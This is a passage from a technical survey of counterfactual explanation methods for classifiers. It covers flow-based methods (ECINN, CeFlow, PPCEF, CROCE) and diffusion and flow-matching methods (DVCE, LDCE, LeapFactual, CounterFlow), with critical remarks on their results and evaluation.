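Averaging is supposed to cancel features unrelated to the class, such as the background, and leave only what distinguishes q from p. Between two normal distributions of equal spread, the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the line joining their means. If the averages match the means in the model, the shift therefore also follows the shortest latent path to the boundary. Generating a counterfactual this way takes one forward and one inverse pass through the network, compared with 9,000 gradient steps for a PN in CEM.

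ECINN returns two images. The first uses the value α₀ that produces a tie, and the second uses 0.8 + α₀/2 to produce a confident prediction. An input whose code lies at the mean of its own class has α₀ = 0.5, so its second image uses 1.05. The rule can fail for unusual inputs. If α₀ is 1.7, for example, the second value is 1.65, which falls short of the boundary. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the second image will reach the target class, but report that it always did in practice.

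They also ran a test with a known answer. They gave each MNIST digit a random new label and encoded it as the position of one white pixel among the top ten pixels of the left column. The digit is therefore unrelated to the label, and fewer than 2% of the pixels matter. A correct counterfactual should move the white pixel and leave the digit unchanged, and ECINN's did so in the example they show. At the tie between the two classes, the white pixel had almost vanished, which makes sense for an image that could belong to either. The test is a good one, but they report it only as pictures, without a score over the test set.

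On ordinary digits, the counterfactuals kept the boldness or slant of the originals. The method did less well on faces, where it had trouble opening and closing mouths. It did show that a network trained to detect lipstick reacted to the whole face. The counterfactual changes for this network looked almost the same as those for a network trained to detect heavy makeup. The two labels often occur together, so the lipstick network had apparently learned to detect makeup in general.

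ECINN can explain only classifiers built as flows, which excludes most networks already in use. *CeFlow* (Duong, Li and Xu, 2023) applies the same shift to tabular data and to any classifier by training a separate RealNVP flow on the data. A separate classifier's boundary need not be flat in latent space or lie halfway between the means, so CeFlow has no formula for α and tries a range of values. The best values were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 on its three datasets. The classifier only supplies labels and checks the result, as in Van Looveren and Klaise's search without the label term, so the direction of change reveals little about how the classifier works.

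The printed formula for the shift wrongly takes the absolute value of the difference between the means. If the means are (0, 2) and (1, 0), the shift from the first to the second is (1, −2), but the formula gives (1, 2), which moves the second entry away from its target. The reported success rate of 100% suggests that the error is only in the paper, not in the code.

Duong and colleagues chose a flow partly for stability. A VAE's encoder usually draws a code at random from a small region, so the same person can get different advice on different runs. Over repeated runs on the law-school data, the variance of CeFlow's L1 distance was about 0.00001, versus 0.001 for a VAE-based method. CeFlow also took about 0.8 seconds, 72% to 94% less time than its six competitors. Its gain in realism was small. On the Adult census data, its average log density was −23.46, compared with −23.57 for the runner-up,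 a method that follows paths through real data points.

Categorical features complicate the claim that flows are exactly invertible. A flow needs continuous inputs, so CeFlow adds random noise to each categorical value before encoding it. The same row can therefore get different codes, as with a VAE, unless the program fixes the noise.

### A density threshold in PPCEF

Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, use a flow in the other way. Their method, PPCEF, searches among the inputs and requires a minimum density. For a target class y′, it solves

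minimise over x′: d(x0, x′) + λ · [max(0.5 + ε − p(y′ | x′), 0) + max(T − q(x′ | y′), 0)]

Here p is the classifier's probability and q is the density of x′ among examples of class y′, according to a flow trained separately from the classifier. The threshold T is the median density of the training data. Both penalties vanish once the label has changed and the density is high enough, after which the search only reduces the distance. With more than two classes, the highest probability of any other class replaces 0.5, so ε has the same role as κ in CEM.

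The flat part of the label penalty has a large effect on distance. When Wielopolski and colleagues replaced the penalty with cross-entropy, which keeps decreasing as confidence grows, the average L1 distance on the law-school data rose from 0.37 to 0.97.

In the two-feature example, half of all inputs have a log density above −0.69. The nearest input that meets this threshold and has a margin of zero is about (0.23, −0.12), at a distance of 0.78. It lies between the two earlier answers, which were 0.45 and 0.96 away, because the search moves into the dense region only until it meets the threshold.

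The density formula seems to need a logarithm. On small images of digits, the average log density is 44 for PPCEF's results and −35 for those of Wachter and colleagues' method. A density of e⁻³⁵ is so close to zero that its slope is too, so a search starting there would get almost no guidance from the density itself, but could still use the slope of the log density.

PPCEF uses a masked autoregressive flow, which rescales and shifts each feature by amounts that depend on the features before it. The flow computes a density in one pass but generates an input one feature at a time, which is slower. This doesn't affect PPCEF because it only needs densities.

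Wielopolski and colleagues chose the masked autoregressive flow after comparing four density models. On HELOC, a dataset of about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, it gave test examples an average log density of 28.7. A kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on each training example, gave 22.4. RealNVP and an older flow called NICE both gave about −21, which is suspiciously close to the highest log density of a standard normal distribution (−0.92 per feature, or −21.1 for HELOC's 23 features). The figures for these two flows are close to the corresponding maximum on all seven datasets, so something probably went wrong in training or scoring them. Only the masked autoregressive flow's lead over the kernel estimate is therefore convincing.

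The main experiment includes CEM and the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise. The table shows results for a logistic regression classifier, with the time each method took for the whole test set.

| Dataset | Method | Above the density threshold | L1 distance | L2 distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school (3 features) | CEM | 26% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 368 |
| | Prototypes | 49% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 1,974 |
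| | PPCEF | 100% | 0.37 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| HELOC (23 features) | CEM | 7% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1,639 |
| | Prototypes | 29% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 9,655 |
| | PPCEF | 100% | 0.90 | 0.23 | 12.4 |
| Digits (64 features) | CEM | 1% | 5.28 | 1.38 | 852 |
| | Prototypes | 11% | 2.53 | 0.63 | 1,946 |
| | PPCEF | 100% | 8.27 | 1.33 | 8.7 |

PPCEF is faster largely because it processes all the inputs at once, while the other methods take them one by one. Its 100% pass rate is close to guaranteed, because the same flow guides the search and scores the result. The other methods' pass rates look worse than they are, because the threshold is a median and about half of all real examples also fall below it. A method that builds counterfactuals from the feature values of real cases had a pass rate of 54% on HELOC and 49% on the law-school data.

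Whether a counterfactual counts as plausible depends heavily on the density model, as a comparison of PPCEF with an earlier method by Artelt and Hammer shows. The earlier method also requires a minimum density, but it uses a mixture of normal distributions. It considers one component at a time so that each problem is convex. Under PPCEF's flow, only 40% of the earlier method's counterfactuals passed on the law-school data and 4% on the digits. On HELOC, the earlier method found no counterfactuals.

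PPCEF enforces its conditions through penalties, so it can fail to meet them. When the classifier was a neural network instead of logistic regression, PPCEF changed the label for 92% of the HELOC inputs. In the same experiment, CEM changed the label for only 42% of the digits. CEM returns only candidates it has already tested, so this low rate is odd and may reflect a fault in how CEM was run.

### Agreement within an ensemble

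A counterfactual just past the decision boundary may stop working when a bank retrains its model. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) addresses this with a method called CROCE, which trains 40 versions of the classifier on random resamples of the training data. For each training example, CROCE computes the consensus s, the average probability that the 40 versions give to class 1. It then trains a masked autoregressive flow that takes s as an extra input. At s = 0.9, the flow models the distribution of examples to which the 40 versions give an average class 1 probability of 90%.

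To move an input into class 1, CROCE solves

minimise over δ and s, with γ ≤ s ≤ 1: ‖δ‖₁ + α · max(τ − log q(x0 + δ | s), 0)

The threshold τ is again the median over the training data, here of the log density. The user chooses γ, the lowest acceptable consensus, and can change it without retraining the flow.

In their abstract, Kostrzewa and colleagues describe γ as the minimum fraction of models that should agree, but s is an average probability. If half of the models give class 1 a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.45, the average is 0.7, yet only half of the models predict class 1.

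CROCE's objective doesn't include the classifier being explained. The method relies on the flow to place the counterfactual where models of this kind agree, and its developers say that nothing formally guarantees the new label. It works in practice, with validity of at least 98.8% in their reported results. But the explanation describes what most such models would learn to predict from the data, so it won't reveal a peculiarity of one particular model.

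The test involved retraining the classifier 30 times with extra data and 30 times on different data from the same source. The table gives the results for a neural network on HELOC. BetaRCE accepts a candidate only after checking it against a sample of retrained models, and RobX moves a counterfactual until the model's predictions around it are stable.

| Method | L1 distance | Label kept, extra data | Label kept, different data |
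|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 1.79 | 79.5% | 65.4% |
| RobX, default | 1.39 | 92.2% | 78.6% |
| RobX, robust setting | 3.35 | 99.9% | 96.8% |
| BetaRCE | 1.86 | 92.7% | 79.2% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 2.20 | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.9 | 3.25 | 99.9% | 97.7% |

High density alone doesn't ensure that a counterfactual stays valid after the model is retrained. With logistic regression, only 42% of the retrained models gave PPCEF's counterfactuals the intended label.

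CROCE is much more robust, but most of the gain comes from moving further from the original. At γ = 0.9, its counterfactuals are about as distant and as robust as those of RobX in its robust setting. Its advantage is clearer at γ = 0.7 with logistic regression, where its counterfactuals kept their label in 99.9% of the models trained on different data, at a distance of 3.38. RobX reached 99.6% at a distance of 4.68. All the retrained models used data from the same stable source, so the 40 resampled models can't show whether the counterfactuals would still hold if a bank changed its lending policy. Kostrzewa and colleagues name this as a limitation.

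### Counterfactuals rather than pertinent negatives

None of these methods has an add-only constraint, so they return counterfactuals rather than pertinent negatives. The latent searches would be hard to restrict to additions, because changing one entry of the latent code can raise some features and lower others. CEM-MAF also penalises latent distance, but it uses attribute functions to enforce this constraint.

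PPCEF and CROCE search in input space, which makes the constraint much easier to add. After each step, the program could reset every feature that had moved towards its base value, as CEM does. This would produce a PN whose realism is measured by a flow. However, the constraint can conflict with the realism requirement. In the two-feature example with base values of 0, the nearest PN lowers x2 to −0.5, five standard deviations from its mean, where the density is far below PPCEF's threshold.

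The changes are also less sparse than is ideal for a contrastive explanation. A step in latent space usually alters every feature a little, and PPCEF's changes to the digits had more than three times the L1 norm of those found with prototypes.

### Whether high density means realistic

The formula gives the exact density under the flow, but the flow may not match the true distribution of the data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models, including flows, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models then gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to photographs of the kind they were trained on.

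One reply, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in a later paper, is to test whether an input's density is typical of the training data, so that a density that is too high is also a warning. The arithmetic of the normal distribution supports this. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a code with 3,072 entries, and the squared length of a random code is nearly always within a few hundred of 3,072. The code with only zeros has the highest density, yet a random draw will almost never come near it. In the two-feature example, the latent change ended at a code close to zero, which is harmless with two features but would be suspicious with thousands.

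Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) looked for the cause in the networks and found that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in all photographs, and learn little about what a picture shows. Changing the design of the layers helped, as did training the flow on features from another network instead of pixels.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that even a perfect density model can't reliably identify anomalies, because density depends on the scale on which a variable is measured. Converting incomes from pounds to their logarithms multiplies the density at each income by that income, so the density at £100,000 rises fivefold relative to the density at £20,000. A density threshold such as PPCEF's could therefore accept an income expressed in pounds and reject the same income expressed as a logarithm.

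These problems matter less for ECINN, CeFlow and diffeomorphic counterfactuals, which don't use the density in their search, although they still depend on how well the flow has learned the data. PPCEF and CROCE aim directly for a high density, so they could exploit the flow's mistakes as an adversarial attack exploits a classifier's.

The evidence is more reassuring for tables than for photographs. Wielopolski and colleagues checked PPCEF's counterfactuals with two outlier tests that don't use the flow. Isolation Forest rated them as normal on average on all seven datasets. The Local Outlier Factor compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are, and a value near 1 is normal. With logistic regression as the classifier, it was between 1.01 and 1.12 on five datasets, but about 65 million on HELOC and 42 million on a set of company audits. Values this large probably come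 from duplicate rows, since a point next to several identical examples looks extremely isolated by comparison. With a different classifier, the value on HELOC was 1.08.

Kostrzewa and colleagues measured the average distance from each counterfactual to its ten nearest real examples of the target class. For the neural network on HELOC, the methods that relied on a flow had smaller distances (0.46 for PPCEF and 0.44 for CROCE at γ = 0.7) than RobX in its default setting (0.56) and BetaRCE (0.67).

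## Diffusion and flow matching for images (since 2022)

Diffusion models and flow matching avoid the memory problem of normalizing flows because their networks don't have to be invertible. Since 2022, many researchers have used diffusion models for counterfactuals of photographs. More recently, LeapFactual and CounterFlow have used flow matching to move an image from one class to another.

### How a diffusion model produces a counterfactual

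A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training mixes an image x0 with random noise ε and teaches a network to predict the noise from the mixture:

x_t = √a_t · x0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so the image gradually disappears. To generate a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step.

A search for a counterfactual starts with the original image instead. It adds noise up to some intermediate step and then removes it, using the classifier's gradient to steer each denoising step towards the target class. Because the classifier was trained only on clean images, the search solves the equation above for x0, using the predicted noise, and gives the classifier this estimate of the clean image.

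The amount of noise limits how much of the image can change. At a_t = 0.25, the original pixel values are halved and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87, which hides fine detail. But averaged over 400 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.04, so large shapes survive. The model then fills in new detail within the old composition. With more noise, larger shapes can change too.

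In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method, DVCE, also penalises the L1 distance from the original image. It scales the gradients of the classifier and the distance to the same length before weighting them, so one pair of weights works for all images. The penalty alone didn't keep the results close enough to the original, so DVCE also starts halfway through the noise schedule, at step 100 of 200. They compared starts at a quarter, a half and three quarters, and judged from example pictures that a half best balanced closeness with visible features of the new class.

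"Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations" compares its method, DVCE, with a direct search in pixel space and with an adapted version of Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method. The comparison uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features a neural network extracts from them. A low value suggests realistic results. Twenty machine learning researchers also judged the images.

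| Method | L1 distance | FID | Meaningful change | Realistic | Subtle change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 12,799 | 17.6 | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| Pixel search | 5,139 | 25.6 | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 35,678 | 27.9 | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

DVCE changed images more than twice as much as the pixel search did, but people recognised the new class more often in its images. Blended Diffusion scored best on realism partly because it sometimes left the image almost unchanged.

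### The influence of a helper model

The classifier in that comparison was adversarially robust, meaning it had been trained to withstand attacks. With ordinary classifiers, DVCE's search made only tiny changes, much like an attack. Augustin and colleagues therefore add a robust classifier as a helper. If the angle between the two classifiers' gradients is more than 30°, they rotate the helper's gradient toward the explained classifier's until the angle is 30°. A small step in this direction still raises the explained classifier's score for the target class.

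Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) found in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* that the helper strongly influences the pictures. Over 100 images, 97.73% of the gradient pairs were more than 60° apart, so DVCE almost always had to rotate. The rotated direction combines 0.87 of the explained classifier's gradient with 0.5 of a perpendicular direction from the helper. The classifier's part is longer, but on its own it makes almost no visible change. In the paper's examples, the helper alone gave similar pictures.

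Augustin and colleagues reported that replacing one helper with another made no more difference than changing the random seed, but the helpers may have learned the same features. Their study of misleading features gives better evidence that the explained classifier has some influence on DVCE's counterfactuals. When the target was "Granny Smith", the robust classifier's counterfactuals contained written text, but those of two ordinary classifiers did not, even though the same robust classifier seems to have been their helper.

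Farid and colleagues replaced the helper with the diffusion model. Their method, LDCE, works on the latent codes of an autoencoder and uses a diffusion model that can predict noise with or without a class name. The difference between the two predictions gives a direction towards the class. At each position in the code, LDCE keeps the classifier's gradient only if it lies within about 50° of that direction.

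On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, this filter cut the FID from 21.7 to 14.0, but the share of images that reached the target class fell from 98.4% to 83.1%. The filter removes whatever the classifier responds to but the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class. Some of that is adversarial noise, but it could also include a real quirk of the classifier that a developer would want to find.

LDCE controls proximity with an L1 penalty and a starting step, which its developers tuned by hand for each dataset. The random noise also affects the explanation, so they recommend generating several counterfactuals with different seeds.

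### Fixed noise and masks

Ordinary denoising can change large shapes only in the early, noisy steps, when changes are hard to confine to one part of the image. In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead add noise once and repeatedly adjust the noisy image at that noise level. A flow model turns each version into a clean image in one step, so the classifier never receives a rough estimate. Masks based on the classifier's gradient confine the change to a region, a perceptual penalty keeps the content similar, and the search stops once the target class is probable enough. *FiRe* reports results at least comparable to those of the strongest recent diffusion method, while running about three times as fast and using an eighth of the computation.

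*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) allows changes only inside a region chosen in advance. This keeps the rest of the image identical, but the resulting counterfactuals can't show whether the classifier reacts to something outside the region.

### Flow matching step by step

Flow matching trains a network v that gives a velocity for every point and time. Following these velocities turns samples from one distribution into samples from another. The basic procedure has four steps:

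1. Draw a starting point a from the first distribution and an end point b from the second.
2. Draw a time t between 0 and 1 and find the point x_t = (1 − t) · a + t · b on the straight line between them.
3. Adjust the network to reduce ‖v(x_t, t) − (b − a)‖², because b − a is the constant velocity along that line.
4. After training, start from a new input and repeat x ← x + h · v(x, t) from t = 0 to t = 1. With 40 steps, h is 0.025.

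Steps 1 to 3 are an ordinary regression, so training never has to follow a whole path. Running step 4 backwards returns to the starting point, apart from small numerical errors.

Many training lines can cross at one point, but the network gives only one velocity there, so it learns the average of the lines' velocities. Suppose digits have two features, class (0 or 1) and slant (−1 or 1), and both slants are equally common in both classes. If training pairs each digit with one of the same slant, the velocity is (1, 0) and the slant never changes. With random pairs, half the lines from slant −1 lead to slant 1, so the initial velocity is (1, 1) and the path first heads towards an upright digit. It later bends back to slant −1, because paths can't cross and half the results must have each slant. A learned path therefore needn't end at the digit its starting point was paired with in training,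 but good pairs make the paths straighter and easier to learn.

### Class information and residual in LeapFactual

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides an image's content into class information and a residual. For a handwritten digit, the class information is which digit it is, and the residual is the handwriting. A counterfactual should replace the class information and keep the residual.

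The method works on latent codes from a VAE or a GAN. For each training image, c is the label that the classifier predicts, z1 is the image's code, and z0 is a random vector from a standard normal distribution. Training minimises the average of

‖v(z_t, t, c) − (z1 − z0)‖², where z_t = (1 − t) · z0 + t · z1

A single network learns a flow from noise to the codes of each class. Lifting follows this flow backwards with the current label, which should remove the class information. Landing then follows it forwards with the target label, which adds the new class.

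For a code with a single entry, we can work out the result. Suppose the entry is stroke thickness, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for 4s, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for 9s. A 4 with thickness 2.5 is one standard deviation above its class mean. It lifts to z0 = 1 and lands as a 9 with thickness 4, one standard deviation above the new mean. The residual is therefore the image's position relative to its class. If both classes had the same spread, this would be the shift between class means that ECINN uses. (Ira Assent is an author of both methods.)

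The stroke becomes thicker here because 9s in the data have thicker strokes, whether or not the classifier responds to thickness.

Theorem 1 states that z0 is a compressed version of z1 and that lifting removes exactly the class information. The proof assumes a perfectly trained flow, codes that capture everything relevant in the image, and a residual that the image and its label fully determine. It also assumes that z0 depends only on the residual, which is most of what the theorem is meant to show. A simpler argument is that training connects every class to the same noise distribution, so a perfect flow takes every class back to it and z0 can't reveal the label.

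The theorem doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual keeps the handwriting style. Suppose slant follows a standard normal distribution in every class, and a flow keeps the slant of 4s but reverses that of 9s. Then z0 would still contain no information about the label, but every right-leaning 4 would become a left-leaning 9. Training on straight lines makes such a reversal unlikely, but only experiments can show how well the style is preserved.

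### Small leaps towards the target class

A full lift and landing replaces all the class information and can carry the image far past the decision boundary. LeapFactual therefore takes many smaller leaps:

1. Encode the image and get its label from the classifier.
2. Lift with the current label and land with the target label, using only a fraction γ of the velocity.
3. Decode the result, get its new label and repeat. Once the label matches the target, lifting and landing cancel out and the image stops changing.
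4. If desired, add leaps in which landing is stronger than lifting. This "injection" moves the image further into the target class.

Cao and colleagues call the results with injection "reliable" counterfactuals. They tested both versions on Morpho-MNIST, a variant of the digit data with tools for measuring handwriting, using 15 leaps at γ = 0.1. The errors below are relative changes from the VAE's reconstruction of the original.

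| Method | Target label reached | Error in area | Error in thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search in a VAE | 82.8% | 0.248 | 0.172 |
| Conditional VAE | 94.2% | 0.256 | 0.086 |
| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 0.167 | 0.081 |
| LeapFactual with injection | 99.1% | 0.230 | 0.090 |

LeapFactual preserved the handwriting best on all six measurements. Injection increased the error on every measurement, by more than a third for area, although Cao and colleagues say that it improves correctness without compromising similarity.

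The classifier only has to supply labels, so in principle it could be a person. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, simulated this by sorting computer-generated faces into "face" and "smiling face". Five leaps at γ = 0.8 gave 70.6% of the faces the target label, and 20 leaps gave 99.3%. Perceptual distance from the original rose from 0.149 to 0.180, compared with 0.555 between random pairs of faces. A real annotator would have to label 20,000 faces for training and then supply another label for every leap.

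### Direct transport in CounterFlow

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow that leads directly from images of one class to images of another. The flow works on pixels, so blurry reconstructions from an autoencoder can't affect the result.

In each training round, the program picks a source class and a target class and draws 256 images that the classifier assigns to each. A VAE encodes the images, and the program pairs every source image with the target image whose code is nearest. The velocity network receives the image, the time and both class labels. Without the labels, only 8.6% of the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, reached the target class.

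Sevellec and colleagues add a classification loss, with weight 0.1, to the flow matching loss. It is computed after a short step along the predicted velocity and penalises the network if the classifier doesn't recognise the target class. The penalty grows with t, so it matters most near the end of the path. After training, generating a counterfactual takes 40 steps and needs neither the VAE nor the classifier's gradient.

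They measured the FID between the counterfactuals and real images of the target class, and between the counterfactuals and the source class.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Validity | FID to target class | FID to source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nearest codes | 99.6% | 105.7 | 3,225 |
| | Random | 99.4% | 112.0 | 3,634 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest codes | 100% | 62.5 | 117.0 |
| | Random | 99.9% | 63.3 | 125.1 |

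Choosing nearby pairs helped only slightly, as the example with slanted digits would suggest. On CIFAR-10, C3LT, a GAN-based method, reached 99.0% validity, but its FIDs were much higher (115.0 and 153.4). FastDiME, a diffusion method, changed only 16% of the labels to the target, so it is a weak baseline.

On MNIST, LeapFactual stayed closer to the source class but matched the target class less well. It needed only 0.86 million operations per image, compared with 175 million for CounterFlow. Sevellec and colleagues didn't run LeapFactual on CIFAR-10 because its VAE would have distorted the photographs too much.

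The MNIST scores have a further weakness, because their FID uses features from the classifier being explained. The classification loss trains CounterFlow to produce images that this classifier assigns to the target class, so a low FID to that class is partly a result of training.

### Where proximity comes from

| Method | What keeps the result close | What the classifier supplies |
|---|---|---|
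| DVCE | L1 penalty, limited noise | Gradients during the search |
| LDCE | L1 penalty, limited noise | Filtered gradients during the search |
| FiRe | Fixed noise, masks, perceptual penalty, early stopping | Gradients during the search |
| LeapFactual | Residual, small leaps | Labels for training and after each leap |
| CounterFlow | Nearby pairs in training | Labels and a loss in training, and the original label |

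The two flow matching methods never minimise the distance between a particular input and its counterfactual, so they may change features that had no effect on the label, like the stroke thickness in the example above. They also have no penalty weight that a user could raise to get a smaller change.

LeapFactual without injection stops soon after the label changes, whereas CounterFlow always follows the path to its end. Sevellec and colleagues observe that the label changes early in most of their examples, and they describe the remaining steps as making the change plausible. In those examples, an earlier image on the path already had the target label. It would be worth testing whether stopping at that image gives a smaller change that still looks realistic.

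The FID between the counterfactuals and the source class compares two whole sets of images, so it can't replace a distance between each counterfactual and its original. Pairing every counterfactual with the wrong original would leave the FID unchanged.

### Whether the picture shows the classifier or the generator

A generator trained on images of digits can turn a 4 into a convincing 9, and any accurate classifier will then label it a 9. The image would be a valid counterfactual even if the generator had no information about that classifier. The conditional VAE in the LeapFactual experiment is close to this case, because it was apparently trained on the dataset's labels rather than the classifier's predictions. The classifier still assigned the target label to 94.2% of its digits.

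Sevellec and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing the classification loss from CounterFlow. The classifier's only remaining role in training was to label the images, and because it was 94.8% accurate, its labels nearly matched the true ones. Validity on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 68.9%. Learning what each class looks like was therefore enough to produce most of the label changes.

The classification loss accounts for the other 31 points, but some of them may come from changes that nobody can see. When the researchers trained CounterFlow to explain an adversarially robust classifier, validity was only 83.5%. They attribute this to the classifier lacking the small, non-robust directions that the loss can exploit. If they are right, some of the counterfactuals for the ordinary classifier probably relied on those directions.

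Cao and colleagues compared two classifiers of galaxy shapes, a weak one trained on 20% of the images and a strong one trained on all of them. They generated counterfactuals for the weak classifier and checked how often the strong one also assigned the new label. A lower perceptual distance means that the counterfactual looks more like the original image.

| Injection leaps | Target label, weak classifier | Target label, strong classifier | Perceptual distance |
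|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 47.4% | 0.065 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 66.2% | 0.082 |
| 25 | 96.1% | 81.7% | 0.132 |

Without injection, more than half of the counterfactuals were assigned to the target class only by the weak classifier. They are poor pictures of that class, but they show where the weak classifier goes wrong. Injection makes the galaxies more typical and doubles their distance from the originals, so we can learn more about galaxies from the "reliable" counterfactuals, but less about the classifier.

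Typical examples are useful for training. Adding the reliable counterfactuals to the small training set raised accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while adding the ordinary ones lowered it to 79.7%. Training on all the real images gave 85.3%. But the researchers used the strong classifier to choose the injection settings, so the improvement depended indirectly on the full dataset.

DVCE's diffusion model never learns class labels, which is an advantage here because any feature of the target class has to come from the explained classifier or its helper. With "bee" as the target, the search added flowers rather than a bee, and with "tench", a kind of fish, it added human hands and faces. Augustin and colleagues traced both to the training photographs, which often show large flowers around the bee or an angler holding the tench.

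Researchers can also use real photographs to test an explanation drawn from a counterfactual. Farid and colleagues generated counterfactuals for pictures that a classifier had got wrong, with the correct class as the target. For a young bald eagle, the search added the white head that the species develops only as an adult. They then collected 50 photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, and the classifier got 88% of them wrong. It was also wrong for 74% of painted wooden spoons and 48% of closed-toe sandals, two other weaknesses they had identified from counterfactuals. They didn't report error rates for comparable photographs of adult eagles or plain spoons, which would have shown how much the suspected feature mattered.
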